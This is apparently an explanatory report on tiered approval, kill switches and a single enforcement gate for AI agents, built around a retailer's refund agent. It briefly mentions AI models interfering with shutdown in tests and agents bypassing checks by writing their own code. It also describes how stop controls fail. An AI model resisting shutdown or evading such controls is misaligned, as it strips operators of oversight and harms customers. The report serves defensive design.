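*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent carries them out alone. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is told. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person's explicit consent.

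AWS advises customers to write the tiers as rules that software checks before the agent can act. An automated filter should reject forbidden actions first, so that reviewers spend their attention only on the ambiguous ones.

The retailer can't take back a refund once the payment company has captured the money, so under a literal reading of the tiers, a supervisor would have to approve every refund, even £60 for a kettle. Sorting refunds by how much the retailer could lose would be better. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds of up to £100 alone, within a daily total. It might then notify the operator of refunds between £100 and £300, and require approval above that.

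The notify tier also needs a delay, because the operator can't stop a payment that has already gone out. The retailer could hold each of these refunds for ten minutes and release it if nobody objects. Customers would hardly notice, since card refunds usually take days to arrive.

AWS's advice on approval requests is less convincing. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning along with the action, its likely impact and the history of the task. In Anthropic's experiment with analysts, those who heard the agent's arguments usually adopted its preference. The retailer could withhold the agent's reasoning until the supervisor has seen the facts and recorded an answer.

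### When no reviewer answers

AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if approvals have no time limit and reviewers are unavailable. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, but leaves the customer to define that default.

If nobody answers an approval request, the gate should refuse it in most cases. If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could get a bad refund through by asking at three in the morning or by flooding the queue with other requests. The retailer might give the supervisor 15 minutes to answer and a second reviewer another 15. After that, the gate would drop the request and tell the customer that a member of staff will reply in the morning. A late approval shouldn't take effect, because a clerk may have paid the customer in the meantime. The agent would have to submit a new request, which the gate would check against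 the latest payments.

The default should generally be whichever option is easier to undo, so refusal is the wrong default when doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. Suppose a fraud agent asks to block a card that a customer has reported stolen. Blocking the card overnight is a nuisance, but the bank can reverse it in the morning, whereas the money a thief spends may be impossible to recover.

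The time limit should be based on how long reviewers take. If a fifth of properly considered approvals take more than half an hour, a half-hour limit will block a fifth of the legitimate refunds that need approval. The retailer would then have to extend the limit or find more reviewers.

A paused agent should stay paused if nobody responds, but an eight-hour pause at £50 a minute costs £24,000. The retailer can reduce that cost by having a second person on call, or by letting the agent keep answering questions while its refunds are on hold.

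### When a person and a trigger disagree

The operator and an automated trigger should each be able to stop an agent independently. If their commands differ, the stricter one should apply, and only a person the company has named in advance should be able to relax it.

It isn't always obvious which order is stricter. A trigger might pause the refund agent while the operator holds payments from all forty of the retailer's agents. The pause restricts the refund agent more, but the hold affects more agents. The gate can keep both in force without ranking them, and let an action through only if no current stop covers it.

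| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| A supervisor approves a refund that a fixed limit forbids | The refund stays blocked |
| The operator holds one refund and a trigger pauses the agent | The agent is paused |
| A trigger's alarm clears while the operator's halt is in force | The agent stays halted |
| The security team shuts the agent down and the finance manager wants only a pause | The agent stays shut down until the person named for shutdowns decides otherwise |

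The NCSC advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). The retailer should go further and name someone for each kind of stop, with a deputy on every shift. The on-call operator could lift a pause on one agent, but lifting a shutdown of all forty should require someone more senior. Neither person should be a manager whose sales target depends on restarting the stopped agents.

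If the trigger's condition still holds when someone lifts a stop, the trigger will fire again. During a product recall, for example, the named person would also need to raise the limit from 20 refunds in ten minutes to perhaps 60. A stop should last until someone lifts it, but a temporary exception like this should expire automatically at the end of the day, because people may forget to remove it and leave it in place for a year.

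Even the strictest order should let the harness record a payment it has already made. Triggers also shouldn't turn a pause into a shutdown if the pause is working. The payments have already stopped, and ending the processes might destroy information the operator needs to find the fault.

### Does this invite too many stops?

If either a person or a trigger can stop an agent, and neither can overrule the other, the agent will stop more often. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could do economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". He was talking about whole models, but a retailer could do similar harm on a smaller scale by stopping its agents too readily.

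The worked example shows when he would be right. Suppose the refund agent sets off 100 alarms a year, five of them real. Pausing for the 95 false alarms costs £57,000, while waiting each time would cost £120,000 in losses from the five real faults. Now suppose a more sensitive monitor raises 500 alarms for the same five faults. Pausing for the 495 false alarms would cost £297,000, so the retailer would do better to wait. It should then limit that monitor to holding individual refunds or alerting the operator, and keep automatic pauses for triggers with a better record.

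A new trigger should also be judged on the stops it adds, since catching faults that existing limits would have caught anyway can make its overall record look good. If it adds 40 alarms a year and only one catches a fault that the other triggers would have missed, 2.5% of the extra alarms are useful, barely above the 2.4% needed. The same test applies to people. If the night clerks' reports identify real faults more often than the monitor's alarms do, the retailer has no reason to make the clerks' stops harder to order.

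### Automatic shutdown first

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, gives automatic shutdown a larger role in its Agentic AI Profile, which extends the US government's framework for managing AI risk. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, the Profile recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, with manual shutdown as a last resort. It also recommends that a person check on an agent after it has run unsupervised for a certain time, made a certain number of calls to other software, or asked for something outside its remit.

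This makes sense for faults that do damage faster than a person can respond, as long as healthy agents almost never cross the threshold. For an ordinary alarm, a pause is far less disruptive. "Last resort" is also risky wording if staff think it means they should wait for the automatic system. A clerk who sees a customer receive £60 twice may notice the fault long before it crosses any threshold.

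The Stanford article praises the Profile for identifying the risks thoroughly but argues that its controls are inadequate. One objection is that its checkpoints come too late. An agent may search, retrieve data and delegate part of a task before it reaches the threshold for human involvement, and by then it has already made the important decisions. The article would instead require approval before each sensitive action. It argues that shutdown can also come too late, because ending one agent doesn't recall the tasks and keys it has already given to others.

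Both objections are strong. An agent that is checked only after 100 calls could leak a customer's records on its third call. But the article goes too far when it claims that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint could fit. The harness carries out each tool request separately, and the approval gate that the article recommends works only if the harness can hold a request. The article also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls without testing how well they work. The retailer can use both an approval step before a large refund and a count that pauses the agent if many small refunds add up.

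### Garman's emergency brake

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, would put most of the effort into limiting what agents can do. In an essay published on 23 November 2026, he compared emergency stops to a car's emergency brake, a last resort in a system where the ordinary brakes and steering keep people safe. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his central recommendation, that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also called on developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

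Amazon's AWS CEO is less opposed to emergency stops than the headline of Bensinger (2026), *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*, suggests. His argument is about which safeguard a company should rely on every day. A company that relies on engineering can still keep an emergency stop, just as a car with excellent steering still has an emergency brake.

The calculation for the refund agent gives him some support. Suppose the payment company tightens the agent's permissions by capping its refunds at £500 a minute. A real fault can then do only a quarter as much harm, and the average cost of waiting falls from £1,200 to £300. The automatic pause still costs £570, so the retailer should now let the operator decide. The cap also limits losses when no alarm goes off.

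A person's permissions can still be too generous for an agent. A clerk who may refund £100 without asking might do so ten times an hour, whereas an agent with the same permission could do it hundreds of times a minute. The agent therefore also needs a speed limit. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that Garman compares models to water that will find any crack in a foundation. If the agent finds a way around the £500 cap, the harm is no longer limited to £500 a minute, and the retailer will still want the emergency brake.

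AWS sells software for restricting and recording what agents do, so Garman is recommending a kind of product his company sells. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that the harder problem is governing agents that run across several clouds and suppliers. She also advised customers to have independent ways to test the controls when one company provides the infrastructure, the agent software and the safeguards.

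### The least disruptive stop

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more concerned with choosing the right stop once something has gone wrong. It warns that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and advises finding the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. This favours pausing one agent over shutting down forty, but only if the pause halts the incident.

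That depends on knowing which agent is faulty. Suppose four refund agents share the work, each costing £50 a minute to pause, and an alarm points to one of them. When the alarm is real, it identifies the right agent only 60% of the time. If it identifies the wrong one, the faulty agent keeps paying out £2,000 a minute until the operator finds it 12 minutes later.

| Chance that the alarm is real | Average cost of pausing the named agent | Average cost of pausing all four |
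|---|---|---|
| 5% | £1,062 | £2,370 |
| 50% | £5,220 | £2,100 |

At a 5% chance, the retailer should pause only the named agent. Above about 18%, pausing all four is cheaper, even though three of them are healthy. Feldgoise and colleagues also accept that the extent of an incident may justify a broader stop. Their example is an agent that has escaped its contained environment without the knowledge of the company running it. Stopping such an agent may take several broad measures and coordination between the organisations that control those measures.

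They also recommend that whoever orders a stop find out who controls the chosen mechanism, how to reach that person, and how to verify that the stop worked. Verification matters most for a narrow stop. If the operator pauses one agent and the wrongful refunds continue, she has probably paused the wrong one and should widen the stop without waiting to find out why.

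## Building one control point for every intervention

If an operator pauses a refund agent and the refunds continue, the control she used may not reach them. Suppose the agent can send payments, issue gift cards, email customers and edit the order database, and its harness runs on a rented server. The server and the four systems the agent acts through probably each have their own way to cut it off. If she needs two minutes to find and use each of these five controls, the last takes effect ten minutes after she starts.

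Separate controls can also conflict. The manager of the gift card scheme might find the agent suspended there, see no explanation and switch it back on, while the operator believes it is still stopped. Nobody can see in one place what the agent is currently allowed to do, and afterwards someone has to reconstruct the night's events from five logs.

The retailer can avoid this by sending every intervention through one actuator, whether a clerk, the operator or a trigger orders it. It can start with the gate in front of the payment company and extend it to all the agent's tools. The gate can then keep a single list of the stops in force and refuse any action that one of them covers. It can also check each intervention command against one authority table and write it to one record.

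If each of the five separate controls works 98% of the time and they fail independently, all five will work only about 90% of the time. An equally reliable single control would stop everything 98% of the time. But when it fails, it stops nothing, so the retailer should keep the separate controls as a backup.

A single control point still has to act at several of Perez's six sites, because blocking tool calls at a gate doesn't stop the harness from running. The gate therefore also needs to send commands to other sites, for instance by telling the cloud company to end the harness's process.

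### Anderson's reference monitor

In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. A hostile user could write a program that switched off the computer's security controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to reach data. Every attempt must pass through the monitor, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

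The simplest way for the retailer to make everything pass through the gate is to keep the payment key in the gate and out of the harness. A refund that bypasses the gate then fails because it has no key. The retailer can do the same with the passwords for email and gift cards. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the email tool the company controls. That function couldn't send anything without the password.

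Kaptein and colleagues also explain that checks inside the agent's own software aren't independent of it, because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them, and the company can't update or audit them separately. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the actuator must be outside the agent's reach. At the retailer, the gate should run under a separate account, and the gate administrator's password shouldn't be in any file or mailbox the agent can read.

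The gate should be small enough for people to work through everything it might do, because testing can find faults but can't show that none remain. Anderson's panel knew of several "tiger teams" that had tried to break into computer systems, and all of them had succeeded. The panel noted that even if one had failed, nobody could have concluded that the system was secure.

Anderson also thought there was "little chance" of making a system secure by adding controls after it was built. This applies to the retailer, which will probably add a gate to an agent it already uses. If an old payment key is still in the harness's settings, the agent can pay without going through the gate. The retailer should replace every key the harness has ever held, rather than copy the current ones to the gate.

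### How six frameworks handle a stop

Khan tested the stop controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan compared what the software did with what an operator would expect from the controls' names and documentation.

| What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|
| Nothing with an outside effect happens while a request awaits approval | A parallel action went ahead in all five frameworks that can ask beforehand; CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run |
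| A rejected action never happens | In the same five, the parallel action had already happened by the time the person could reject it |
| Resuming doesn't repeat finished work | Both versions of LangGraph repeated it; LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI did not |
| Nothing more happens after a cancellation | All six let at least one kind of tool finish afterwards |
| Nothing more happens after a timeout | Three let the action finish afterwards; CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete |

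These are engineering faults or, in some cases, design choices, and they can occur even when the agent does not resist being stopped. Khan leaves it to each framework's developers to say which are bugs. The differences between frameworks suggest that the faults are avoidable.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request, to find out when a request fails to hold other actions. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. LangGraph finishes the current step before it stops, so a supervisor couldn't have prevented those 577 actions by answering faster.

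Khan then tested whether live models would trigger the fault, running each of four models 300 times in LangGraph on three tasks chosen because they were likely to trigger it.

| Model | Runs in which an action went ahead during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

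The differences came entirely from how the models planned their work. Whenever a model issued the relevant actions together, LangGraph carried out one of them during the pause, but DeepSeek never issued them together.

The 18% isn't an estimate of how often the retailer's own agent would have this problem, because Khan picked the tasks. The more natural benchmark tasks covered customer service for shops and airlines. On those, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of requests that contained a change, and none of them also contained a harmless lookup. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches did contain several changes. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a colleague, it asked for both together in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and emailing her is a similar job.

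Newer models may plan differently, so an update to the retailer's model could make the problem more or less common even if the framework stays the same. There is also little evidence of harm in practice. Khan found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, but none described a parallel action taking effect while someone was deciding. An operator might not notice this happening, so the absence of reports is only mildly reassuring.

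More robust workflow software would solve part of the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that a program can recover after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat finished work, but a parallel action still went ahead while the workflow waited for approval. Its documentation includes no guarantee that parallel actions will wait, so a company that wants the whole agent to pause has to add that control itself.

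### Khan's gate

SoundGate, the gate that Khan built outside the frameworks, requires each tool to ask permission before it changes anything. The gate makes these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
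5. Otherwise, release it.

To recognise a repeated action, the gate needs the action's name to stay the same when the framework reruns a step. The retailer could build the name from the word "refund", the order number and the item. If the harness generated a new name for each attempt, the gate could let the same £60 refund through twice. If two different items shared a name, the gate would block the second refund, which would annoy the customer but be much easier to notice and correct than a duplicate refund.

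Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, and no action went ahead during the pause. Khan also ran 20 customer service conversations in which the gate approved every change automatically. It released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. The conversations typically lasted more than half a minute, so nobody would notice the delay. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so it survives a crash, the typical delay is roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. These delays don't include the time a person takes to decide.

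The gate was small enough to check thoroughly. Khan proved properties of a mathematical model of its logic and compared that model with the real program over 12 million operations. This work exposed two faults that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice. Such a fault would be much harder to find in a program that also looked for fraud and sent alerts.

The gate's main assumption is that every tool that can change something calls the gate before acting. The code for this call is only 22 lines of Python, but a company has to find every tool that needs it, which Khan considers the main burden. A tool the company misses will act without permission, and nothing will show that it did.

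Khan solves this by having the operating system block each tool's access to every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact another system, so someone will probably fix it. Network restrictions don't cover changes made through shared files or memory, which need further controls. Khan implemented all of these restrictions and controls only on Linux.

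The gate can't recall a payment it has released or determine whether a supervisor was right to approve it. Khan wrote both the gate and the tests, which ran on benchmarks and small programs rather than a company's live agents. Even so, the results are good evidence that one external gate can correct the same fault in several frameworks. They provide much less evidence about whether a company could connect all its tools.

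A check before each action is also insufficient when the action takes a long time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts policy checks, monitoring, recovery and human override for robots into one layer outside the agent. In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer blocked 96% of unauthorised actions, and simpler systems that only checked beforehand did about as well. But when conditions changed during an action, the simpler systems never detected the change. The full layer reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22%.

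Most refunds finish too quickly for this to matter. But if the agent submits a file of 300 refunds as a single action, the gate cannot intervene after the first payment. The retailer should make the agent submit them separately or in small batches.

### Keeping the decision out of the gate

The gate should enforce decisions and leave most of the judgement to people and triggers. Deciding whether a refund looks fraudulent may require a model, the customer's history and rules that change every month. To enforce that decision, the gate needs only a list of stops and a way to refuse an action. If the retailer keeps detection and enforcement in separate programs, it can improve its fraud detection without the risk of breaking the stop.

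The separation also limits the damage from a faulty monitor. A monitor that sends commands can do only what the authority table allows, such as pausing one agent. If it were part of the gate, the same fault might shut down all forty agents or let every refund through.

The gate still has to check who sent each command. In Khan's design, every approval or rejection carries a code that only someone with a secret key can compute, and the gate ignores a decision with a missing or incorrect code. The retailer should give each person and each trigger a separate key. If they all shared one, anyone who obtained it could impersonate the operator, and the record wouldn't show who had given a command.

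### A common format for commands

Security teams already have a standard language, OpenC2, for telling different companies' products what to do. It comes from the standards body OASIS and was designed for defending computer networks. A command must have an action and a target, such as "deny" and a particular file. It may also have arguments, such as when to start and how long to continue, and a profile, which identifies the function that should carry it out. OASIS approved version 1.0 as a committee specification and published a draft of version 2.0 in May 2024.

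A profile lists the parts of the language that apply to one kind of device and can add new parts, as OASIS explains in OpenC2's architecture. The retailer could write a profile for stopping agents and define "pause" and "revoke" in it for its own systems. In response to the same command, the cloud company could then suspend a process and the payment company could refuse a key.

OpenC2 assumes that someone has already decided to act and that both sides have proved their identity. Its four main components don't include a reason or the name of the person who made the decision, so the retailer would need to add both. The table shows what two commands to the gate might contain.

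| Field | From the on-call operator | From an automated trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Command number | 4127 | 4126 |
| Ordered by | The operator, through her own account | The refund-rate trigger, version 3 |
| Target | A £600 refund on one order | The refund agent |
| Scope | That action only | Every running copy of the agent |
| Strength | Hold | Pause |
| Reason | The delivery record contradicts the complaint | 21 refunds in ten minutes |
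| Expiry | Refuse the refund after 30 minutes without a decision | None; alert a second person if nobody responds within 15 minutes |

The target and the scope need separate fields because "the refund agent" is ambiguous. If two copies are running and a command reaches only one, the other will keep paying refunds. The retailer should also decide in advance whether a pause covers tasks that the agent has passed to other agents. The pause usually should cover them, because those tasks may also involve sending money.

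Expiry is the field most likely to cause an accident. OpenC2 lets a sender specify how long an action lasts. This is useful for blocking a suspicious internet address for a day, but a paused agent would restart automatically when the time ran out. The retailer should therefore leave the field empty for a pause. A hold on a single refund can expire safely, as long as the refund is then refused.

The gate also needs a reply from every system it forwards a command to. An OpenC2 device ignores any command that names a profile the device doesn't support, so a missing reply could mean that nothing has stopped. If the cloud company doesn't confirm within a few seconds that it has suspended the agent's process, the gate should report the stop as incomplete and alert the operator.

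### The stopping sequence

A complete shutdown has five steps. Their order matters because the agent can keep making payments until the gate blocks it, and because later steps can destroy information that earlier steps need.

| Step | At the retailer | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | The gate refuses every new refund, gift card and email from the agent | It takes almost no time and limits the harm while people do the rest |
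| Settle actions in progress | The gate asks the payment company about every refund it has released without a confirmation | It needs working access to the payment company |
| Revoke credentials | The retailer withdraws the agent's access to the gate and its tools | It stops stray copies of the agent from acting later |
| End processes | The cloud company ends the harness and anything the harness launched | The harness may be needed until then to explain what it was doing |
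| Preserve state | The retailer locks the saved copies of the agent's memory, queue and settings | Investigators need them as they were at the stop |

Anything the harness holds only in memory disappears when its process ends, so the retailer has to copy it beforehand.

Suppose the gate has released 14 refunds of £60 each that the payment company hasn't confirmed. The payment company reports that it has paid nine, can still cancel three, and has no record of the other two. The operator cancels the three, saving £180. She gives a clerk the two unrecorded refunds to check in the morning and marks the nine as paid so nobody pays those customers again.

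Settling needs a time limit, because the payment company might be slow or unavailable. After perhaps two minutes, the gate should continue with the shutdown and leave a person a list of the unsettled refunds. If the payment key has been stolen, the retailer should revoke it immediately, before settling the refunds, because the thief doesn't have to go through the gate. The retailer can then settle the refunds with a separate key that can look up and cancel payments but can't make them.

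Weaker interventions need only part of the sequence. A hold needs the first step, applied to a single action. A pause needs the first two steps, and a revocation needs the first three.

### What has to keep running

Shutting everything down can remove a safeguard along with the hazard. On the night of 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil stood unattended on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The driver had left one locomotive running because its compressor supplied air to the brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, which also cut off the air supply to the brakes.

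With the compressor off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. The driver had also set some handbrakes, but too few to hold the train alone. About an hour after the firefighters left, the train rolled down into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the railway employee sent to meet the firefighters had no background in operating locomotives. Nobody at the scene recognised that the engine was helping to hold the train.

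The retailer's equivalent might be a small program that receives payment confirmations. If it runs on the same server as the harness and the cloud company shuts down that server, the retailer loses the confirmations that arrive overnight. A clerk then finds refunds that look unpaid and sends them again. The retailer should move the program to another server before it needs to stop the agent.

The gate, its record and some route for customers who need help must also stay on. An agent that does protective work, such as blocking stolen cards, needs a replacement before anyone stops it. For each agent, the retailer should write down what has to continue, what keeps it running and who takes over the agent's work. The on-call operator should be able to read this list at any hour, because the person who built the agent may be unavailable.

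### States and late commands

The gate should allow only certain changes between an agent's states.

| Current state | Changes the gate allows |
|---|---|
| Running | To paused, revoked or shut down |
| Paused | To running, revoked or shut down |
| Revoked | To shut down, or to paused once the agent has new credentials |
| Shut down | To paused, for checks before a restart |

Before an agent that has lost its credentials or its processes can run again, it returns to a paused state, with its refunds still blocked, so that someone can check it.

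An agent's listed state is only useful if it matches what the agent can do. In GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for a small vendor's product, an agent can be active, suspended or permanently revoked. Even after revocation, any tokens (temporary credentials) the agent already holds remain valid until they expire. An operator who sees "revoked" could easily assume that the agent has no access left.

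The state also has to survive a restart of the control software. Cohorte AI's *kill switches*, from a small open-source monitoring project, describes an option to save stops to disk, whether a person or a rule ordered them. A stopped agent then stays stopped until someone explicitly revives it. Without that option, restarting the gate's server could put every stopped agent back to work.

Because the gate keeps each stop in force separately, a resume command should list the stops it lifts and leave the others in force. That way, a resume command that arrives late can't lift a stop its sender didn't know about.

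| Command or request | Situation when it arrives | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| The same pause again | The pause is in force | Confirm it and change nothing |
| A pause from a second person | The first person's pause is in force | Add it as a separate stop |
| An approval | Someone has rejected the refund, or the request has expired | Refuse it |
| A rejection | The gate has already released the refund | Report that it came too late and start settling the payment |
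| A stop delayed by a network fault | Someone has since restarted the agent | Pause the agent and ask whether the stop still applies |
| A refund request from a leftover process | The agent is shut down | Refuse it |

An operator with a poor connection may get no reply and press the stop button several times. If the gate confirms a repeated command without acting on it again, those presses create only one stop for someone to lift. Each press must send the same command number, so her phone should keep the number until the gate replies.

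Khan's gate already handles several of these cases. If the supervisor rejects a refund after the retailer's gate has released it, the rejection has no effect. The gate should notify the supervisor of this, or she may think she has prevented the refund.

### Okta's and MuleSoft's kill switches

Companies that sell controls for AI agents use the term "kill switch" for different things. Okta, whose software manages logins and access, offers one that only a person can operate. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

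*Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, describes an automatic monitor combined with a manual stop. The monitor watches traffic between agents and their models and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. An administrator must review each flag before any quarantine, and either clears the flag or confirms the quarantine, which blocks the agent's access to the model.

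| | Okta | MuleSoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what detects the problem | The customer's own monitoring | Built-in detectors and the customer's rules |
| Who orders the stop | An administrator | An administrator |
| What the stop cuts off | The supply of new tokens | The agent's access to the model |
| What may continue | Requests that use existing tokens | Tool calls that the model has already requested |
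| What the customer must set up | Alerts and a written procedure for responding | Two policies on every connection to a model |

Okta's product leaves the customer the most work when an agent has to be stopped. If the retailer's tokens lasted an hour and the administrator forgot to revoke them, an agent paying £60 every ten seconds could send out another £21,600 before they expired. Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers but that no current release has them. Until it does, a trigger at the retailer can only alert someone who knows the procedure.

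MuleSoft's separation of detection from enforcement is closer to the design the retailer needs, but it depends heavily on correct settings. Both policies must identify the agent the same way, or the quarantine may block a different identity from the one the monitor flagged. If the customer adds no detection rules, the monitor lets everything through and detects nothing. By default, it also waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem, so an operator who misses the first alert may not get another for some time.

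In a marketing blog post, MuleSoft says that a quarantine blocks the agent across every connection to a model at once, but according to its documentation, this happens only where the customer has applied the policy. The post also says that restoring an agent returns it to the "exact state" it was in before the stop, with no need to repair data by hand. That may be true of the agent itself, but restoring it can't undo a refund that the payment company completed in the meantime.

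An automatic kill switch may cover only one kind of failure. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that detects when something keeps starting an agent on the same records, sends an alert, and can disable whatever is starting it. This prevents wasted spending, but it wouldn't stop an agent from paying the wrong customers at a normal pace.

A retailer that already uses Okta or MuleSoft could have its gate send commands to them in a wider stop, if their software allows it. Cutting the agent off from its model would stop it from making new plans, and disabling its identity would stop it from logging in again. The retailer would still need its own gate to block refunds the model had already requested, and someone to deal with payments already on their way.

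## What happens when the single control point fails

The retailer stops its forty agents through one gate, so a single fault there could leave it unable to stop any of them. The gate's server might crash, or a faulty update might let every refund through while the operator's screen still shows the agents as paused. An attacker who took over the gate could lift every stop and use the payment key stored there. An angry employee with the right password could halt all forty agents on the busiest day of the year.

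The gate could also be too busy to respond. Suppose it handles requests one at a time and takes 10 milliseconds for each, roughly what Khan measured for a gate that saves its decisions to disk. It can then handle 100 requests a second. If forty agents each retry a refused request ten times a second, they send 400 a second. After a minute, 18,000 requests are waiting, and a stop command that joins the same queue takes effect three minutes later. The retailer can prevent this by giving commands their own queue and limiting retries, but it has to do so before the emergency.

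### Perez's case for several stopping sites

Even a gate that never failed would control only part of the system, because a halt at one of the six sites doesn't stop the rest. Perez would therefore have the law require every firm that controls a site to keep a working way to stop the agent there, and to use it when ordered. A plan for stopping the agent would bind all of these firms before the agent went into service.

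Perez doesn't think either concentrating or spreading the power to order stops would solve the problem. A single authority would need a line of communication to every site, and it would have to sequence the interventions correctly and check that each had worked. Dividing the job between agencies, with one supervising model developers and another supervising computing firms, would make coordination even harder.

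But the authority to order a stop and the ability to carry it out can belong to different parties, as Perez points out. The retailer can therefore keep one table of who may order what and still have more than one firm able to carry out the order.

Perez also expects some stops to fail under any arrangement, and would limit what an agent can do irreversibly before it is stopped. For example, a bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a storage company might keep deleted files recoverable temporarily. Suppose the payment company holds each refund for ten minutes. If the gate fails and the retailer needs eight minutes to notice and call, the payment company can still cancel every wrongful refund. Perez would reserve such delays for actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

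### The Salem reactor, February 1983

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey needed its backup for automatic shutdown twice in four days. The electric current that held the reactor's control rods above the core passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down.

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when neither breaker opened on the automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. According to an analysis published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the investigation that followed focused on why they had needed to, and didn't reveal that the breakers had failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that control room indications and computer data showed the failure, but workers restarted the plant without realising it had happened.

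Three days later, at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system sent another signal. Both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later.

The fault lay in each breaker's undervoltage attachment. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to Plant Restart* explains that this device turns the electrical signal into the movement that opens the breaker. It acts when its voltage drops, so a power cut would also have shut the reactor down, but the design did not protect against a sticking latch. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

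The manual control worked because it used a different device, a shunt relay, to open the same breakers, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. If the breakers had jammed, the manual control would have failed too. In earlier reported cases, one breaker in such a pair had failed to open.

The plant replaced the attachments and tested the new ones extensively. The NRC fined its owner $850,000, the largest fine it had imposed until then. It also required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to the shunt relays, so that one worn device could no longer block it. Under NRC guidance, manual and automatic shutdown should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final devices that carry out the action. Salem's manual control came fairly close to that standard, since it shared the breakers with the automatic system but not the worn attachments.

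An NRC task force proposed adding a second shutdown system of a different design. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how this would address the problem, which the task force had traced to poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, because a plant that neglects one system may also neglect a second. But a different design would still have helped at Salem, where the same kind of worn part disabled both breakers.

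The retailer would repeat Salem's mistake if it ran two copies of the gate on two servers and counted them as separate safeguards. Both copies would have the same software, administrator and updates.

### How much a backup helps

Suppose the gate fails once in every 1,000 times that someone needs it. A second gate is equally reliable, and the two have no weakness in common. The chance that both fail together is

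1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each gate's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad update. This is a common-cause failure, and its chance is

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The other 95% of failures are independent and coincide less than one time in a million, so they barely affect the total. The 5% that are shared make the pair about fifty times less reliable than it would be if all failures were independent.

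| Arrangement | How often every control fails |
|---|---|
| One gate | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two gates, nothing shared | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two gates, 5% of failures shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three gates, 5% of failures shared by all | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two gates, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 91,000 |
| One gate and a crude backup that fails 1 time in 100, nothing shared | 1 in 100,000 |

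A third gate adds almost nothing because the bad update disables it too. The crude backup fails ten times as often as a gate but is about five times as useful as a second gate with a 5% overlap. The retailer's backup could be as simple as a phone call to the payment company.

These figures are illustrative, and the retailer would find the 5% hard to measure. The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance. A thief looks for weaknesses and can disable both controls at once if one stolen password opens both.

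A backup control can also stop the agents when it shouldn't. If each control wrongly stops the agents once a year, two controls will do so about twice a year. A backup that only a person can trigger keeps that number down.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

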